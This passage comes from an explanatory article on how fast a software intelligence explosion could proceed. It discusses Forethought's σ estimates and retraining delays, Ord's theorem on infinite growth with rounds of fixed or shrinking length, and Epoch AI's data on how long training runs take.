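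Finally, if σ were 0.7, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make AI software improve only about five times as fast as today. Forethought considers any cap below ten implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. It settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1, but that range uses the same untested formula, so the warning about extrapolation still applies. Forethought says the choice within the range makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table the two ends of the range already differ threefold when AI labour has grown 1,000-fold.

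Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold in under a year, despite limited chips. Chan and colleagues say that settling the question will take more data.

If experiments do have to grow with training runs, the speed of the feedback loop depends on how fast companies can add chips. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. OpenAI's stock of computing power, probably worth more than $15 billion at the time of the estimate, was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. A feedback loop that had to wait for chips could still compound, but over years rather than months.

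### Why growth can't become infinite in fixed rounds

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to build a better system before they can use it. Ord compares this delay to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second long, because it takes that long to travel between them. The steps in AI may last months or years.

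Rounds that shrink fast enough are one of two conditions in Ord's theorem on when such progress can become infinite by a fixed date. Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and the gains from all of them must add up without limit. If T_n is the length of round n and ΔA_n is the gain in capability from that round, then

A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

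The Σ sign means the sum over all rounds. The sum of their lengths can be infinite even if the rounds shrink towards zero. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 31 rounds take just over four years and 12,367 take just over ten. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which all the rounds are over.

With these lengths, capability stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by an astronomically large number. If the lengths shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, then the infinitely many rounds together take only about 101 times as long as the first. Capability becomes infinite within that time, even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to it.

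Solomonoff's model meets both conditions, since computer speed doubles in successive rounds of 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, which add up to 4 years. The table compares it with a hypothetical process whose rounds always last three months but multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 and so on.

| Time since the start | Solomonoff's shrinking rounds | Fixed three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1,024 |
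| 2 years | 2 | about 69 billion |
| 3 years | 4 | about 3 × 10^23 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | about 10^36 |
| 4 years | infinite | about 9 × 10^40 |

The process with fixed rounds never becomes infinite, yet it is far ahead until a tiny fraction of a second before the four years are up. No real technology could keep up gains like these. The comparison shows only that we can infer very little about how fast growth is in the meantime from whether it ever becomes infinite.

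Doubling times can mislead for the same reason. With fixed rounds, the doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about three weeks in the fourth, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone watching only the doubling time might conclude that an infinite value was approaching. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether one is, because the theorem depends on all future rounds.

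The fact that training takes months is therefore a good argument against infinite growth, which hardly anyone argues for, but a minimum cycle time still allows extremely fast growth. If each three-month round doubled capability, it would rise 16-fold in a year. Ord considers it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over from human researchers, continue at a high but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and flatten as capability nears a ceiling. He also points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still bring a decade of progress each year.

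A minimum cycle time also makes breakthroughs more important. Once rounds can't get shorter, growth can speed up only if each round brings a larger gain. If an ordinary three-month round doubles capability and a round with a breakthrough multiplies it by eight, the breakthrough round achieves as much as three ordinary ones and saves six months.

### What sets the length of a round

The training run is probably the slowest unavoidable step at present. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. In July 2025, Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

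This trend has an economic limit. For a given release date, a longer run performs more computation but has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve g-fold a year, the best length is 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 4.05 and the best length is about 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI estimates a best length of 6 to 14 months, and it expected training runs to reach the limit around 2027.

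The same formula implies that faster progress makes shorter runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, tripling every five weeks instead of every year, the best run length would fall to about one month. Today's training times are a poor guide to the minimum during an intelligence explosion. A shorter run on the same chips does less computation, though, so the company relies on better algorithms to make up the difference.

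Developers can also improve an existing model by repeating the later stages of training, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. These changes take effect much sooner than training a new model from scratch. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out quickly if nothing else changes. For example, an agent could redesign the software around it in seconds, but it would soon exhaust the gains available with the same underlying model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either route can go, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes limit progress.

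### How much retraining would slow the loop

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay in two ways. The first starts from a rough guess that, after full automation, software has to double five times before the pace of improvement doubles. If no effort is duplicated, that corresponds to an r of 1.25.

To double the overall pace, developers also have to halve the length of training runs. They can do this by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most. In a much more aggressive case, where one doubling would have been enough, developers need two.

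The second estimate is a simple simulation in which AI research becomes fully automated while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the simulation.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
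| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last row also assumes that the first doubling of software comes more than twice as fast. From results like these, Forethought concludes that if the first training run takes 100 days, an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless developers get large gains without retraining.

Capability becomes infinite in the simulation only because the simulation retrains the AI continuously. This could never happen if training runs had a minimum length, according to Ord's theorem. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how much retraining slows the process (by a factor of two to three and a half) than for predicting when it will end.

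That delay is much longer than 20% because the simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research. The first estimate assumes developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Automation has been gradual so far, which favours the smaller delay, but training runs were still getting longer in Epoch AI's data, which favours the larger one. More recent figures would help decide between them, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times for both the first phase of training and reinforcement learning.
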